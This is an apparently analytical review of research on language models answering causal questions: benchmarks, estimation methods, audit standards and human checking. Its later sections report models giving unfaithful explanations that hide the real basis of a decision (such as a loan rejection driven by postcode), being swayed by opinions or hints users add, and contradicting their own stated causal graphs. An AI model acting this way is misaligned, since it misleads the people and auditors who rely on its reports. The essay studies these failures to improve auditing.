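|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 13 | 68.2% | 26.7 points |
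| Counter-intuitive | 8 | 69% | 13.8 points |

Models averaged 72.9% on the five ambiguous findings. They were no worse at surprising findings overall, but step-by-step reasoning helped them about half as much on those. One proposed explanation is that a model's first intuition anchors the reasoning that follows.

This is plausible, but eight cases are very few. Accuracy was only 39% on the daycare fines and 38% on American laws on carrying concealed handguns, so the other six must have averaged about 79%, well above the accuracy on the obvious findings. The labels are also questionable, since He assigned them and agreement among the three annotators who checked them was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect.

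A bigger problem with the answer key is that giving the same answer every time can score well. The remaining 14 findings were yes/no questions, and the models got 98.7% of them right. But the correct answer to all 14 is no, so always answering no would score 100%. Among the other 26 questions, "no significant change" is never correct and "decrease" is correct 14 times. Always answering "decrease" would score 54%, which is higher than GPT-4.1's 51.7%. Claude Opus 4.6 got 61.7%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 69.6% and GPT-5.2 got 94.3%.

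GPT-5.2 may have scored well because it remembered the studies, since He deliberately picked ones prominent enough to be in the training data. A study's citation count had no relation to accuracy, which He takes as evidence against recall, but this evidence is weak because every study in the test is well known. The models were also easily swayed from correct answers. When a prompt mentioned that some analysts thought the policy had no effect, average accuracy on the 26 questions fell from 72% to 34%.

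*EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger test that bears more directly on grounding. It used a language model to extract 10,490 findings from 2,595 economics and finance papers, each with a description of where and when it applied. Nineteen models had to predict whether an effect was positive, negative, mixed or absent. The best got about 84% right. Some of the remaining errors may be mistakes in the answer key, because economists who checked a sample approved 86.6% of the entries that the researchers kept. When a study had found no significant effect, the models predicted this only 19% of the time. This fits the earlier evidence that models tend to report causal links that aren't there.

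In another task, Lee and colleagues gave the models a finding from one study and asked about a similar effect elsewhere. For example, they told the models that a field experiment in China's Jiangxi province had found that higher subsidies led more people to take out insurance, then asked whether subsidies would have the same effect on an American insurance exchange.

The models averaged 74.75% on this task, but copying the first study's answer every time would have scored 70.12%. When the two studies had different answers, the average fell to 44.27%, 11.5 points lower than when the models didn't see the first study. Seeing the first study presumably helped when the two agreed, but an accurate finding from a setting with a different answer was worse than no source. CausalWorld is exposed to this risk because it merges reports from different countries and dates.

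Misleading sources seem to affect stronger models less. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 80.6% of the conflicting cases right. When the researchers deliberately falsified the first study's result, it got 87.7% right, while the average was below 60%.

### Experiments as the answer key

Tests that compare a causal estimate with an experimental result go back to LaLonde's 1986 study of job training. The programme had randomly assigned applicants to training or a control group, so the difference in earnings between the two groups gave a trustworthy estimate of the training's effect. LaLonde then replaced the control group with people from national surveys who hadn't taken part in the programme. A good statistical method should have adjusted for the differences between these people and the trainees and recovered the experimental result.

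Many of the estimates were far from the experimental result. The programme served people with very poor job prospects, who earned far less than the typical survey respondent before the training began, so a simple comparison made the training look harmful. The adjustments didn't reliably fix this. The design is valuable because it can expose such a failure. Without the experiment, nobody would have known which estimates were wrong.

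*End-To-End Causal Effect Estimation from Unstructured Natural Language Data* (Dhawan, Cotta and colleagues, 2024) presents NATURAL, a method that estimates a treatment's effect from text such as patients' Reddit posts. For example, it could use posts in which people with migraine report whether they took a drug and whether they improved. The core statistical methods predate language models. The researchers compared NATURAL's estimates with results from randomised trials.

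| Migraine | Improved with the drug | Improved without it |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 20 of 40 | 3 of 10 |
| Mild | 9 of 10 | 28 of 40 |

Overall, 58% improved with the drug and 62% without it, so the drug looks slightly harmful. But it helped by 20 points in both groups. The overall figures mislead because people with severe migraine were more likely to take it. One way to correct for this is to give more weight to people whose choice was unusual for their group:

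effect = (1/n) Σ [TY / e(X) − (1 − T)Y / (1 − e(X))]

Here T is 1 for people who took the drug, Y is 1 for people who improved, X is severity, and e(X) is the share of people at that severity who took the drug (0.8 for severe and 0.2 for mild). The first term is (20/0.8 + 9/0.2)/100 = 0.70 and the second is (3/0.2 + 28/0.8)/100 = 0.50, so the estimated effect is 20 percentage points.

Reddit posts don't come in a table like this. NATURAL gets the numbers in four steps.

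1. Filter the posts. Simple rules remove ones that are too short or off topic, and a language model keeps those that mention both a relevant treatment and its outcome.
2. Apply the trial's entry criteria. If the trial admitted only adults, the method drops posts from people who state that they are younger.
3. Fill in the table. For each post, the model estimates the probability of each combination of treatment, outcome and background facts. If severity is unclear, the post can count partly as severe and partly as mild.
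4. Calculate the effect with a formula like the one above.

Dhawan and colleagues estimated causal effects from text in six datasets, two that they constructed from marketing data and four of Reddit posts about migraine and diabetes. Every estimate fell within 3 percentage points of the experimental result. This is the best evidence so far that a system can estimate a causal effect accurately from ordinary text, because the experimental results did not depend on the text, the model or a causal graph. But the test covered only six datasets, and an error of 3 points matters much more if the true effect is 4 points than if it is 20.

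NATURAL also needs strong assumptions. An expert has to choose background facts that cover every important common cause of treatment and outcome, and LaLonde's estimates failed on this point. The people who post have to resemble the people in the trial. The model also has to fill gaps in the posts correctly. Dhawan and colleagues point out that if every post were blank, this last assumption would require the model to have already learned the whole pattern of treatments and outcomes. The less the posts contain, the more the estimate depends on what the model learned in training, which may include the published trial. Trials that report their results after a model's training ends would make a cleaner test.

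Even a perfect estimate from NATURAL would be an average over many people, not an answer about any one of them.

### Testing a graph against data

The tests so far score answers. A dataset can also test the graph itself, because a graph with missing arrows implies that some variables are unrelated once we hold others fixed. Take the chain

travel restrictions → jet fuel demand → price of crude

If restrictions affect the price only through demand, knowing whether there were restrictions should not help us predict the price once we know demand. Suppose we have 200 weeks of data, half of them with restrictions.

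| Jet fuel demand | Price fell, with restrictions | Price fell, without restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 60 of 80 weeks (75%) | 15 of 20 weeks (75%) |
| Normal | 5 of 20 weeks (25%) | 20 of 80 weeks (25%) |
| All weeks | 65 of 100 weeks (65%) | 35 of 100 weeks (35%) |

Across all weeks, the price fell much more often when restrictions were in place. Among weeks with the same demand, it fell equally often with and without restrictions, so the chain passes the test. If the price had fallen in 85% of low-demand weeks with restrictions and 45% of low-demand weeks without them, the chain would have failed, and another route from restrictions to the price would have to be added to the graph. Real data never match this neatly, so analysts use a statistical test to decide whether a difference is larger than chance would produce.

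Other graphs pass the same test. The data in the table fit all three of these equally well:

- restrictions → demand → price
- restrictions ← demand ← price
- restrictions ← demand → price

The three graphs differ on what would happen if a government imposed restrictions. In the first, imposing restrictions raises the chance of a price fall from 35% to 65%. In the other two, it has no effect on the price. The graphs are Markov equivalent, which means that no amount of data of this kind can distinguish them. The data do rule out restrictions → demand ← price, a graph that implies restrictions and the price are unrelated over all weeks.

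The test can also miss a hidden common cause. Suppose a pandemic leads governments to restrict travel and also leads people to stop flying, and the restrictions have no effect. If the pandemic isn't in the dataset, the table could look the same as it would if the restrictions had reduced flying, and the chain would pass even though its first arrow is false.

*CausalFusion*, by Casadei, Bhaduri and colleagues, combines these tests with a language model. The model proposes a graph from the names and descriptions of the variables. Software then reports which of the graph's implied independences fail, which arrows look unnecessary, and whether the graph fits better than versions with its variables shuffled. The model revises the graph and rates its confidence in the new version. The process repeats until that rating reaches 0.80 or five rounds have passed.

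The tests used data from Amazon's delivery stations, with a graph drawn by experts as the reference, and synthetic shop data with a known graph. The table shows how many arrows would have to be added, removed or reversed to match the reference graph, so lower is better. PC and LiNGAM are statistical methods that use only the data.

| Method | Amazon data | Synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| PC | 25 | 20 |
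| LiNGAM | 22 | 15 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, first proposal → final graph | 6 → 6 | 8 → 7 |
| Nova Pro, first proposal → final graph | 6 → 3 | 3 → 2 |
| Nova Premier, first proposal → final graph | 11 → 17 | 5 → 18 |

Casadei and colleagues conclude that the combination beats the older methods, although Nova Premier's final graph was worse than LiNGAM's on the synthetic data. Most of the advantage was present in the first proposals, before any test. The feedback clearly helped Nova Pro on the Amazon data, barely changed Claude's graphs, and made Nova Premier's much worse. Nova Premier had put more weight than the others on passing the tests. It also rated its confidence in its two final graphs at 1.00 and 0.95, so a model's confidence rating was again a poor guide to the quality of its work.

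The experts' graph may also contain a mistake. Amazon calculates a station's utilisation by dividing its package volume by its capacity, but the graph has no arrow from volume to utilisation. It therefore implies that the two are unrelated, which can hardly be true. If a model added the arrow in response to the failed test, its graph would move further from the reference. Such a mistake can't explain the result on the synthetic data, where the reference is exact.

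Nobody could run these tests on the whole of CausalWorld, because most of its variables have a value in only one document. But a researcher could take a small part of the graph, such as the chain from restrictions to crude, and test it on weekly figures for flights, fuel use and prices. An article that explains why fuel demand fell gives the direction of the arrow, which the figures can't show. The figures could reveal a route that the articles don't mention, such as restrictions also reducing car journeys and therefore demand for petrol.

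## Auditing an answer about the world

Few readers of a causal answer have an experiment or dataset to test it against. They have the answer and its trace (the steps, relations and passages that lead to it). The first half of the proposal's fifth premise is that a person can use this trace to check the answer.

People use the word "audit" for activities that differ in what the auditor checks, what they check it against, and who the auditor is. An accountant who checks a company's sales against its bank statements may discover that some sales never happened. Adding up the columns again won't reveal this, and neither will having the bookkeeper who invented the sales check them from memory. For a causal answer, the auditor may be an expert, an ordinary user or another model. They may check a sentence, an arrow in a causal diagram or a final number, and may compare it with a passage, a dataset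 or nothing outside the model.

### A standard for individual claims

Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, propose a standard for AI systems that search the literature and write long reports. An auditor checks each claim against the sources it cites. To make this possible, the system has to store a graph that runs from the sources through its reasoning steps to the claims. The standard has four measures:

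- Provenance coverage is the share of claims with a complete path back to a source.
- Provenance soundness is the share of citations in which the source supports the claim. A checker scores each pair of claim and source from 0 to 1, and the pair counts if its score is above a threshold.
- Contradiction transparency is the share of the conflicts between sources that the report mentions.
- Audit effort is the average number of minutes an expert needs to verify a claim.

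Suppose a model explains a fall in oil prices with ten causal claims, each citing one article. A reader can follow all ten links, so coverage is 100%. But only four of the articles support the claims that cite them, so soundness is 40%. The table shows what happens if the model changes its citations but not its claims.

| Version of the answer | Coverage | Soundness | Claims with a supporting source |
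|---|---|---|---|
| One citation per claim | 100% | 40% | 4 of 10 |
| The six bad citations removed | 40% | 100% | 4 of 10 |
| Ten good citations added to one supported claim | 100% | 70% | 4 of 10 |

Coverage counts claims and soundness counts pairs, so neither gives the last column, which is probably what most readers want to know. The paper's example confuses the two counts. In the text, a soundness of 0.25 means that one claim in four has a complete path, but in the caption it means that one pair in four is valid.

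The other two measures are harder to calculate. Somebody has to find all the conflicts before calculating what share of them a report mentions. Rasheed and colleagues suggest estimating audit effort by counting the steps and sources in a claim's path, which is quicker than timing experts. But one step to a 40-page study may take longer to check than five steps to five short sentences. Rasheed and colleagues also require verification to take much less effort than generation. A model can write a report in minutes, so this requirement only makes sense if the comparison is with a person doing the research from scratch.

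Rasheed and colleagues proposed the standard without running an experiment, so they have no evidence that readers catch more errors in reports that score well. Others have measured or built parts of it. An earlier audit that Rasheed and colleagues cite found that the citation accuracy of such systems was 40% to 80%, so the soundness in the invented example is low but not unrealistic. *ScientistOne* (2026) describes a working verifier that drops every claim marked as unsourced, which automatically raises coverage, then uses a model to check whether the abstract of each cited work supports the claim that cites it. But an abstract is a poor reference for causal claims, because many abstracts describe correlations in causal language. In *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, a judge decides separately whether the cited source supports each claim and whether all the available evidence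 does. That seems a better design, because the newspaper article on oestrogen and heart disease would pass the first test and fail the second.

### Causal-Audit

*Causal-Audit* (Lan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that audits causal links rather than citations. It answers questions about whether a change would make an outcome more or less likely, and it has no documents to consult. Asked whether a production cut would raise the price of crude oil, it would work as follows.

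1. Build a graph towards the target. Starting from the production cut, a model proposes up to three direct effects of each variable. It keeps the two variables that look most likely to lead to the oil price and repeats the process, up to four steps from the start.
2. Discard paths that contradict the premise. A path from the production cut through "higher output" has to go.
3. Score each arrow. A model is asked what would happen to the effect if the cause were removed or reversed, and its confidence in the arrow becomes a score from 0 to 1.
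4. Multiply the scores along each path, and drop the path if the product is below 0.6.
5. Combine the remaining paths. Each one counts towards "more" or "less" in proportion to its score. If the result is too close, a model reads the paths and can overrule the graph.

Suppose a path runs from the cut to smaller stocks, then to more competition between buyers, then to a higher price, and its arrows score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The product is 0.504, so the system drops the path even though every arrow scores above 0.6. Multiplying is reasonable if the scores are independent probabilities, but it penalises detailed explanations. The system would drop a path of five arrows that each score 0.9, because their product is 0.59, but keep a path with a single vague arrow that scores 0.65. Multiplying also doesn't test whether the arrows fit together. CauseNet's chain from lightning to cancer would pass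 with 0.86 if each of its arrows scored 0.95.

The source of the graded scores is unclear, because the prompt printed in the paper has the model answer only true or false. With those answers, every product would be 1 or 0 and the threshold would make no difference.

Lan and colleagues tested the system with three small models on three sets of two-choice questions. They compared it with asking the models directly, asking for step-by-step reasoning, and two methods that explore several lines of reasoning. Each cell in the table gives the accuracy of the best of these four alternatives, then that of Causal-Audit.

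| Benchmark | Questions | Llama 3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Ministral-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus (medical records) | 200 | 66.0% → 67.0% | 46.0% → 74.5% | 60.5% → 81.5% |
| WIQA ("what if" questions) | 212 | 56.1% → 67.9% | 41.5% → 65.1% | 56.1% → 60.4% |
| Questions made from CauseNet | 100 | 77.0% → 79.0% | 81.0% → 87.0% | 71.0% → 79.0% |

Causal-Audit came first in all nine comparisons. On WIQA, it also beat CDCR-SFT, the training method from Li and colleagues, by 12 points with Llama and 20 with Mistral.

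I would not read much into the size of these gains, since the reported accuracy is the best of several attempts and some of the baselines are strangely bad.

When Lan and colleagues prompted Mistral directly, it answered 31.1% of the WIQA questions correctly. Reversing every answer would have scored 68.9%, more than Causal-Audit's 65.1%. A model that does so much worse than guessing probably misread the questions or the answer options, and a more structured prompt could fix that without any audit.

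The answer keys are also weak. The medical labels record whether patients with a given symptom have the disease more often, which is an association. The CauseNet labels come from multiplying the signs of the arrows along a path, so "lightning makes cancer more likely" could count as a correct answer.

No experiment removes the audit to measure its contribution. Lan and colleagues varied only the size of the graph and the length of the paths, and accuracy on WIQA with Llama ranged from 62.3% to 67.9%. Even the lowest figure beats the best alternative, so the method as a whole seems to help there, but the graph might account for all of the gain.

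### A checker without outside evidence

Causal-Audit checks the causal links a model proposes against the same model's judgments about those links. If a model's training text leads it to claim that oestrogen protects the heart, it will probably also claim that women would have more heart disease without oestrogen. This kind of audit can reveal that two claims contradict each other, but it cannot show that a consistent set of claims is false.

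The paper's case study suggests that it can miss clashes too. The question was whether the absence of fatigue and muscle aches makes Chagas disease, a parasitic infection, more or less likely. The system correctly answered "less". On one path behind this answer, feeling well worsens a patient's overall health, and better health makes Chagas disease more likely. On another, feeling well increases the risk factors for the disease, which raise the probability of infection, which lowers the probability of Chagas disease. Each path contains two absurd arrows whose errors cancel out, yet the arrows on the retained paths scored about 0.9 to 1.0.

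One reply to this objection is that the trace was still useful even though the automatic audit failed. Anyone who reads those arrows can see that something is wrong, whereas the bare answer "less" would have looked fine.

Even a poor checker removes some errors. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 80% of proposed arrows are right, and that the checker accepts 95% of the right ones and 70% of the wrong ones. The share of right arrows rises from 80% to 84%. If the checker were given passages as evidence and accepted only 20% of the wrong arrows, the share would rise to 95%. Most of the improvement in this example comes from giving the checker evidence.

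Models can judge fairly well when given a text. In *GRID* (2026), which concerns graphs built from computer security reports, human reviewers agreed with a model's verdict on 86% of 378 items. They saw the verdict before giving their own, which may have raised the figure. In *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026), two people and two models each judged 3,000 possible arrows in descriptions of patients. Agreement between people and models averaged 0.673, compared with 0.631 between the two people.

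But a model judge can hardly be reliable on texts where experts can't settle the answer. For *Selective Reception* (2026), two scholars judged 147 relations that a model had extracted from commentaries on the medieval rabbi Nachmanides. Their agreement on which relations were correct was only 0.18, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. On the 60 relations where the scholars did agree, Claude Opus 4.6's agreement with them was 0.35 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 0.04.

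### Data, evidence bundles and reference estimates

An older system also used a model's memory as the reference, but it started from data. In *An Explainable AI Approach to Large Language Model Assisted Causal Model Auditing*, Zhang, Fitzgibbon and colleagues (2023) used the PC algorithm to infer a causal graph from data on health, crime and education, then asked ChatGPT about one arrow at a time. For each pair of variables, ten prompts covered both directions and every combination of "higher" and "lower", and the model rated each statement from 1 to 4. It gave a 4 to the statement that a change in the share of people in poor health changes life expectancy, and a 2 to the reverse. The system charted the ratings so that an analyst could decide what to do with the arrow.

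GPT-4 got the direction right 103 times out of 110. Its ratings were less clear, with a median of 2 for correct statements and 1 for reversed ones. It also suggested other variables that might explain a link. For food quality and violent crime, it listed poverty as a strong mediator (a step between cause and effect) and socioeconomic status as a strong confounder (a common cause of both). Poverty and socioeconomic status are nearly the same thing, but an analyst estimating the total effect should adjust for a confounder and not for a mediator. The design has an advantage over Causal-Audit because errors in the data are likely to differ from errors in the model's memory, and a person makes the final decision. Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether analysts made better graphs with it.

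*OntoKG-EQ* (Nasir, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) checks whether an explanation includes the evidence that decided the answer. Its method, evidence-boundary auditing, tests the same condition first on the whole knowledge graph, then on the facts declared as the finding's support, and finally on the facts that reach the reader. Each test returns true, false or unknown.

One of Nasir and colleagues' rules flags a company if its share price or trading volume moves unusually after an announcement. In 2 of 21 findings, the volume had triggered the flag but the explanation omitted it. Both findings were true in the full graph, but the reader couldn't confirm them. After a repair, all 21 explanations were sufficient. Nasir and colleagues didn't study causal claims, but the same fault could easily occur in a causal answer, for example if the graph stores a passage for every arrow but the answer shows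 only some of the passages.

The method can't detect a neatly formatted link to the wrong source, or a wrong number that leaves the verdict unchanged, so a complete explanation can still contain a false number. A separate check of the original documents found that the data gave Pakistan's main stock index as 157,496.1 on two consecutive days, but the regulator's report gave 154,421.43 and 153,866.17.

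When a causal answer comes from a calculation on data, an auditor can compare it with a reference estimate. In *CausalVerify*, Zhang, Parra and colleagues (2026) had models write code to estimate an effect, and accepted any result within 50% of their own estimate from the same data. Of 426 analyses that ran without an error message, 15.5% failed this check. In an early trial, models from two companies returned the same wrong estimate, 5.075 instead of 1.428, so agreement between models would have been misleading. Reading the conclusions wouldn't have helped much either, because the stated direction of the effect, as judged by a simple keyword test, was right in 68% of the correct analyses and 60% of the incorrect ones.

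### One answer, audited in full

Suppose somebody asks a model about the week in which the airline from the earlier example took in 47 million dollars, and it answers:

> Without the travel restrictions, the airline would have taken in 87 million dollars that week.

The trace contains the three steps and ends with 100 − 20 + 7 = 87, where the 7 stands for unobserved factors. The auditor redoes the arithmetic, which is correct, and then follows each number back to the relation or value it came from and to an (invented) passage.

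| Relation or value | Passage | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue was 47 | "Revenue for the week was $47 million" (company results) | Supported |
| The outbreak was severe | "Hospitals in the capital were nearly full" (newspaper) | Supported, if one city is enough |
| Restrictions cut revenue by 40 | "The travel ban costs us $40 million a week," the finance director said (newspaper) | The claim is there, but with no method behind it |
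| A severe outbreak cuts revenue by 20 | "Many passengers were too frightened to fly" (newspaper) | The direction is supported, but not the amount |
| Normal revenue is 100 | "Weekly revenue averaged $100 million last year" (annual report) | Supported, if last year was typical |

The answer does not depend on the 20, although its lack of support looks like the most serious problem. If a severe outbreak cut revenue by only 10, the unobserved factors would come to −3 instead of 7, and the answer would still be 100 − 10 − 3 = 87. The normal revenue of 100 cancels out in the same way. The answer is therefore the recorded revenue plus the effect of the restrictions, 47 + 40, so the auditor should spend most of the time checking the finance director's 40.

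The director may have wanted compensation from the government. She may also have compared revenue before and after the ban, which would wrongly attribute to the ban the revenue lost from passengers who stayed at home out of fear. If the true effect was 30, the answer should have been 77. The restrictions very probably reduced revenue, but the figure of 87 is only as reliable as the estimate of one person with a stake in the matter.

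The auditor had to judge whether nearly full hospitals in one city make an outbreak severe, whether to trust the director, and when to stop looking for better evidence. It also takes some thought to notice that the trace leaves out a possible effect of the restrictions. They may have slowed the outbreak, in which case more people would have been afraid to fly if there had been no restrictions. No passage in the table mentions or suggests this. *ClaimReceipt* (2026) argues that an auditor evaluating AI agents needs a list of claims fixed in advance as well as evidence for each one, because otherwise omissions stay invisible. But even that list wouldn't reveal an arrow that nobody had thought of. The auditor also can't tell from any of this whether the model really reached 87 by these steps.

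### The time and accuracy of human checking

The best measurements of ordinary readers come from *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), in which 162 people judged answers that a model had supposedly extracted from news articles about endangered animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third a model's explanation of why the answer was right. The last column below follows from the accuracy and acceptance rates, assuming exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

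| Support | Seconds per answer | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | about 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | about 81% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | about 40% |

The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but the difference in errors caught is large. Readers who saw an explanation accepted nearly everything, including most of the wrong answers. This supports the proposal's emphasis on passages, since a trace of the model's own reasoning may make readers less careful. When answers combined information from several places, as many causal answers do, readers were significantly more accurate with the full article than with the explanation. The participants weren't experts, however. The model was also told to justify the answer, and a more balanced explanation might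 do less harm.

These participants also had to look at the evidence to be included in the analysis. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), people evaluating a model's responses opened the sources for only 37% to 46% of them. Showing evidence can raise trust whether or not anyone examines it properly. When Nasir and colleagues added evidence to their findings, the average trust rating from 17 people rose from 2.93 to 5.79 out of 7. They have designed a test of whether people also make better judgements, but haven't run it.

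At 33 seconds per claim, checking only whether the passage contains each claim would take five and a half minutes for a ten-claim answer. A fuller check would take 25 to 100 minutes, at the 2.5 to 10 minutes per claim that Taranukhin and Shwartz estimated for legal claims. Drawing up a reference graph is slower still. Student annotators needed roughly an hour to transcribe each of the diagrams that Saklad and colleagues used. Their transcriptions were very consistent, and out of 879 arrows, a second annotator missed 22 and added 5.

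Experts can find it hard to verify difficult claims even in their own field. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) had specialists check claims in AI-written research reports, and hid among them some claims with known answers. Four in five of the hidden claims contained a planted error, such as a reversed cause and effect. The specialists got 60.8% of the hidden claims right, although they had published in the area and their full pay depended on passing these tests. Huang and colleagues note that a single claim can take hours to verify and that a report may contain hundreds.

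The specialists did much better as referees. Whenever an AI agent disagreed with the current verdict on a claim, it had to submit its evidence, and a specialist decided which side had the better case. After four rounds, accuracy on the hidden claims was 90.9%. Some of the improvement may come from looking at the same claims again.

Yue, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *FactReview*, also found that AI assistance can help. Their system links each claim in a scientific paper to evidence for or against it, and runs the paper's code where possible. In a study of 36 papers, reviewers who used it found 9.4 problems per paper in 24.8 minutes, versus 5.6 in 95.6 minutes without it. The system still marked 6.8% of the flawed or doubtful claims as supported, and a reviewer in a hurry might not recheck those.

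Both results seem to conflict with those of Irons and colleagues, whose readers did worse with a model's help. The most likely explanation is that the model in their study argued for the answer on the screen, while the other two systems pointed out possible errors and gave people evidence for judging them.

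## Auditing a model's explanation of its own answer

The second half of the proposal's fifth premise is that the trace shows how the answer arose. The audit of the airline's 87 million dollars did not settle this, because the model may have written a tidy calculation to fit a figure it got some other way.

A causal claim about the world and a model's explanation of its own answer need different audits. "The production cut raised the price of oil" is a causal claim about the oil market. "I answered that the price rose because this article reported a cut" is a causal claim about the model, and it can be true even if the article is wrong. An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually caused the model's answer.

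Claims about a model are in one respect much easier to test than claims about the world. Nobody can rerun a week in the oil market, but anyone with access to a model can ask it the same question again with one thing changed. This mostly removes the fundamental problem of causal inference, because the model starts each new conversation in the same state. A model may still answer the same question differently on different runs, so a tester has to repeat each version and compare how often each answer comes up.

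### A reason that is true of the world and false of the model

Suppose a bank asks a model whether to approve a loan. The model rejects the application and explains that the applicant's debts are 45% of her income, and that people with high debts default more often. The bank's records confirm both points. It then runs three versions of the application 30 times each, with these invented results:

| Application | Rejected |
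|---|---|
| As submitted | 27 of 30 |
| Debts reduced to 20% of income | 26 of 30 |
| Different postcode | 5 of 30 |

High debts do lead to defaults, as the explanation claims, but the model based its decision mostly on the postcode. If the applicant pays off her debts and applies again, the model will probably reject her again. Conversely, an explanation that cited the postcode would describe the model correctly even if postcodes had no effect on defaults.

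Changing one thing at a time can also mislead. Suppose the model rejects anyone who has high debts or a recent missed payment, and the applicant has both. Reducing only her debts doesn't change the decision, and neither does deleting only the missed payment, although both are reasons for the rejection. The tester has to change both at once to see the effect.

### Holding a model to its own causal graph

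Causal-Audit's path scores rate how plausible an arrow is, not whether the model used it, so they can't settle such questions. *Do LLMs Follow Their Self-Reported Causal Graphs?*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes a test that can, which treats a model's reported causal graph as a contract. The model first draws a graph for a whole task, such as predicting which borrowers will default. It later makes predictions about individual cases in fresh prompts that don't include the graph, and the auditor checks whether those predictions are consistent with the graph.

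One check changes something that is irrelevant according to the graph, and the prediction should stay the same. A second check adds information from after the outcome, which the model should not use. For a loan, this could be a note that the account went to a debt collector.

Whether a graph makes a variable irrelevant can depend on what other information the model has. Suppose a model draws arrows from income to default and from income to postcode. In this graph, the postcode doesn't cause default, but it is a clue to income. If the application states the income, the postcode adds no information about default, and a prediction that changes with it contradicts the graph. If the application leaves the income out, a model that follows its own graph could reasonably use the postcode.

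The audit covered university admissions and loan defaults. The graphs the models drew were often clear enough to test against their predictions, and the predictions frequently contradicted them. Neither random variation between runs, instability in the graphs, nor differences in predictive accuracy fully explained the contradictions. Reminding the models of their graphs did not fully remove the contradictions, so forgetting alone does not explain them.

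Accuracy is a poor guide here because breaking the contract can improve it. A note from a debt collector predicts default very well, but a bank won't have one when it decides whether to lend. A model that rejected every applicant would also pass both checks without using its graph, because no irrelevant change would alter its predictions. The checks test the arrows that the graph leaves out, so an auditor also needs to change the stated causes, as the bank did with the debts.

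*Before Normative and Moral Alignment*, a position paper on the same kind of audit, points out that a biased or false graph can still be faithful. If a model's graph has an arrow from postcode to default and its predictions follow the graph, critics at least know what to object to. A fairer graph doesn't help them if the predictions don't follow it. The paper adds that larger models' predictions can't be assumed to follow their graphs.

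### Predicting what would change an answer

Most explanations are less structured than a graph, so researchers often judge them by whether they help someone predict what the model will do when the input changes. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a system that finds odd behaviour in a model's responses and runs experiments to investigate it.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, had to explain a line of code that multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by "max", rounds it down and adds "min". With max = 10 and min = 2, the result ranges from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma wrongly stated that the range ended at about max. When the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses, which showed that the original names had misled the model.

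Each investigation produces claims that a particular edit would change how often the model behaves in a particular way. The researchers labelled a claim true if the edit shifted the rate by at least 50 percentage points and false if it shifted the rate by at most 15, and they dropped the claims in between. The false claims are plausible, because each came from an idea the investigator had thought worth testing.

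Strong models could judge these claims fairly well from the transcript alone. The usual score is the chance that a model rates a random true claim above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. On claims about Gemma, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.81, GPT-5.5 0.82 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.79. Opus correctly judged 73% of the true claims and 74% of the false ones. Three tools that read Gemma's internal activity did not improve any of these models' judgments.

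Models did much worse when asked about themselves. In one test, a user asked for a verdict on a personal dispute and added an opinion, such as "I'm pretty sure the poster is not the asshole". In another, an exam question came with a hint, such as a professor's supposed answer. The researchers then asked the model whether its answer would change without the opinion or hint. Qwen3-8B almost always answered yes, while the much larger Qwen3.5-397B almost always answered no. The added text had changed the answer in half of the cases, so neither model was much more accurate than chance.

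The table shows the effect of training the models on tens of thousands of claims about their own behaviour. The accuracies are calculated from how often each model answered yes when the hint had mattered and when it had not. The last column shows results for Claude Opus 4.8, which judged the same transcripts as an outside observer.

| Model and type of hint | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8 |
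|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 50% | 87% | 78% |
| Qwen3-8B, exam hint | 50% | 65% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 50% | 56% | 65% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam hint | 59% | 72% | 80% |

The training helped with hint questions even though it included none, so the skill carried over to a new setting. But it doesn't seem to have given the models access to their own internal workings. Karvonen and colleagues trained a different model on the same data about Qwen3-8B, and it predicted Qwen3-8B's behaviour as well as Qwen3-8B itself did.

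Written reasoning can be misleading too. A version of Qwen3-8B that reasons before it answers was asked to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, every time, and its reasoning included the true statement that the show was a big hit. When the researchers moved the show to the end of the list, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses, about what picking two shows at random would produce. The show's popularity apparently had little to do with the choice.

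A complete investigation by Claude Opus 4.6 cost about two dollars. At that price, a bank that wants to know why a model rejected an application should run the experiment instead of relying on the model's explanation.

### The case for self-explanations

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion with a different measure in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They used a four-step test to assess 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on yes/no decisions about cases such as patients who might have heart disease.

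1. The model decides a case and explains its decision.
2. The researchers pick a similar real case from the same dataset, differing in at most two features. The second patient might be older, for example.
3. Another model predicts what the first will decide about the second patient, once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The first model decides the second case, which shows whether the predictions were right.

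If A is the accuracy without explanations and B the accuracy with them, the score is

(B − A) / (1 − A)

which is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver. For example, if explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, they achieve 9 of a possible 30 points, and the score is 30%. Explanations that made no difference would score zero, and misleading ones would score below zero.

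Across 7,000 pairs of cases, every model had a positive score, from 11% to 37%. The average was 43% for diabetes but 6% for moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It let the car continue and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

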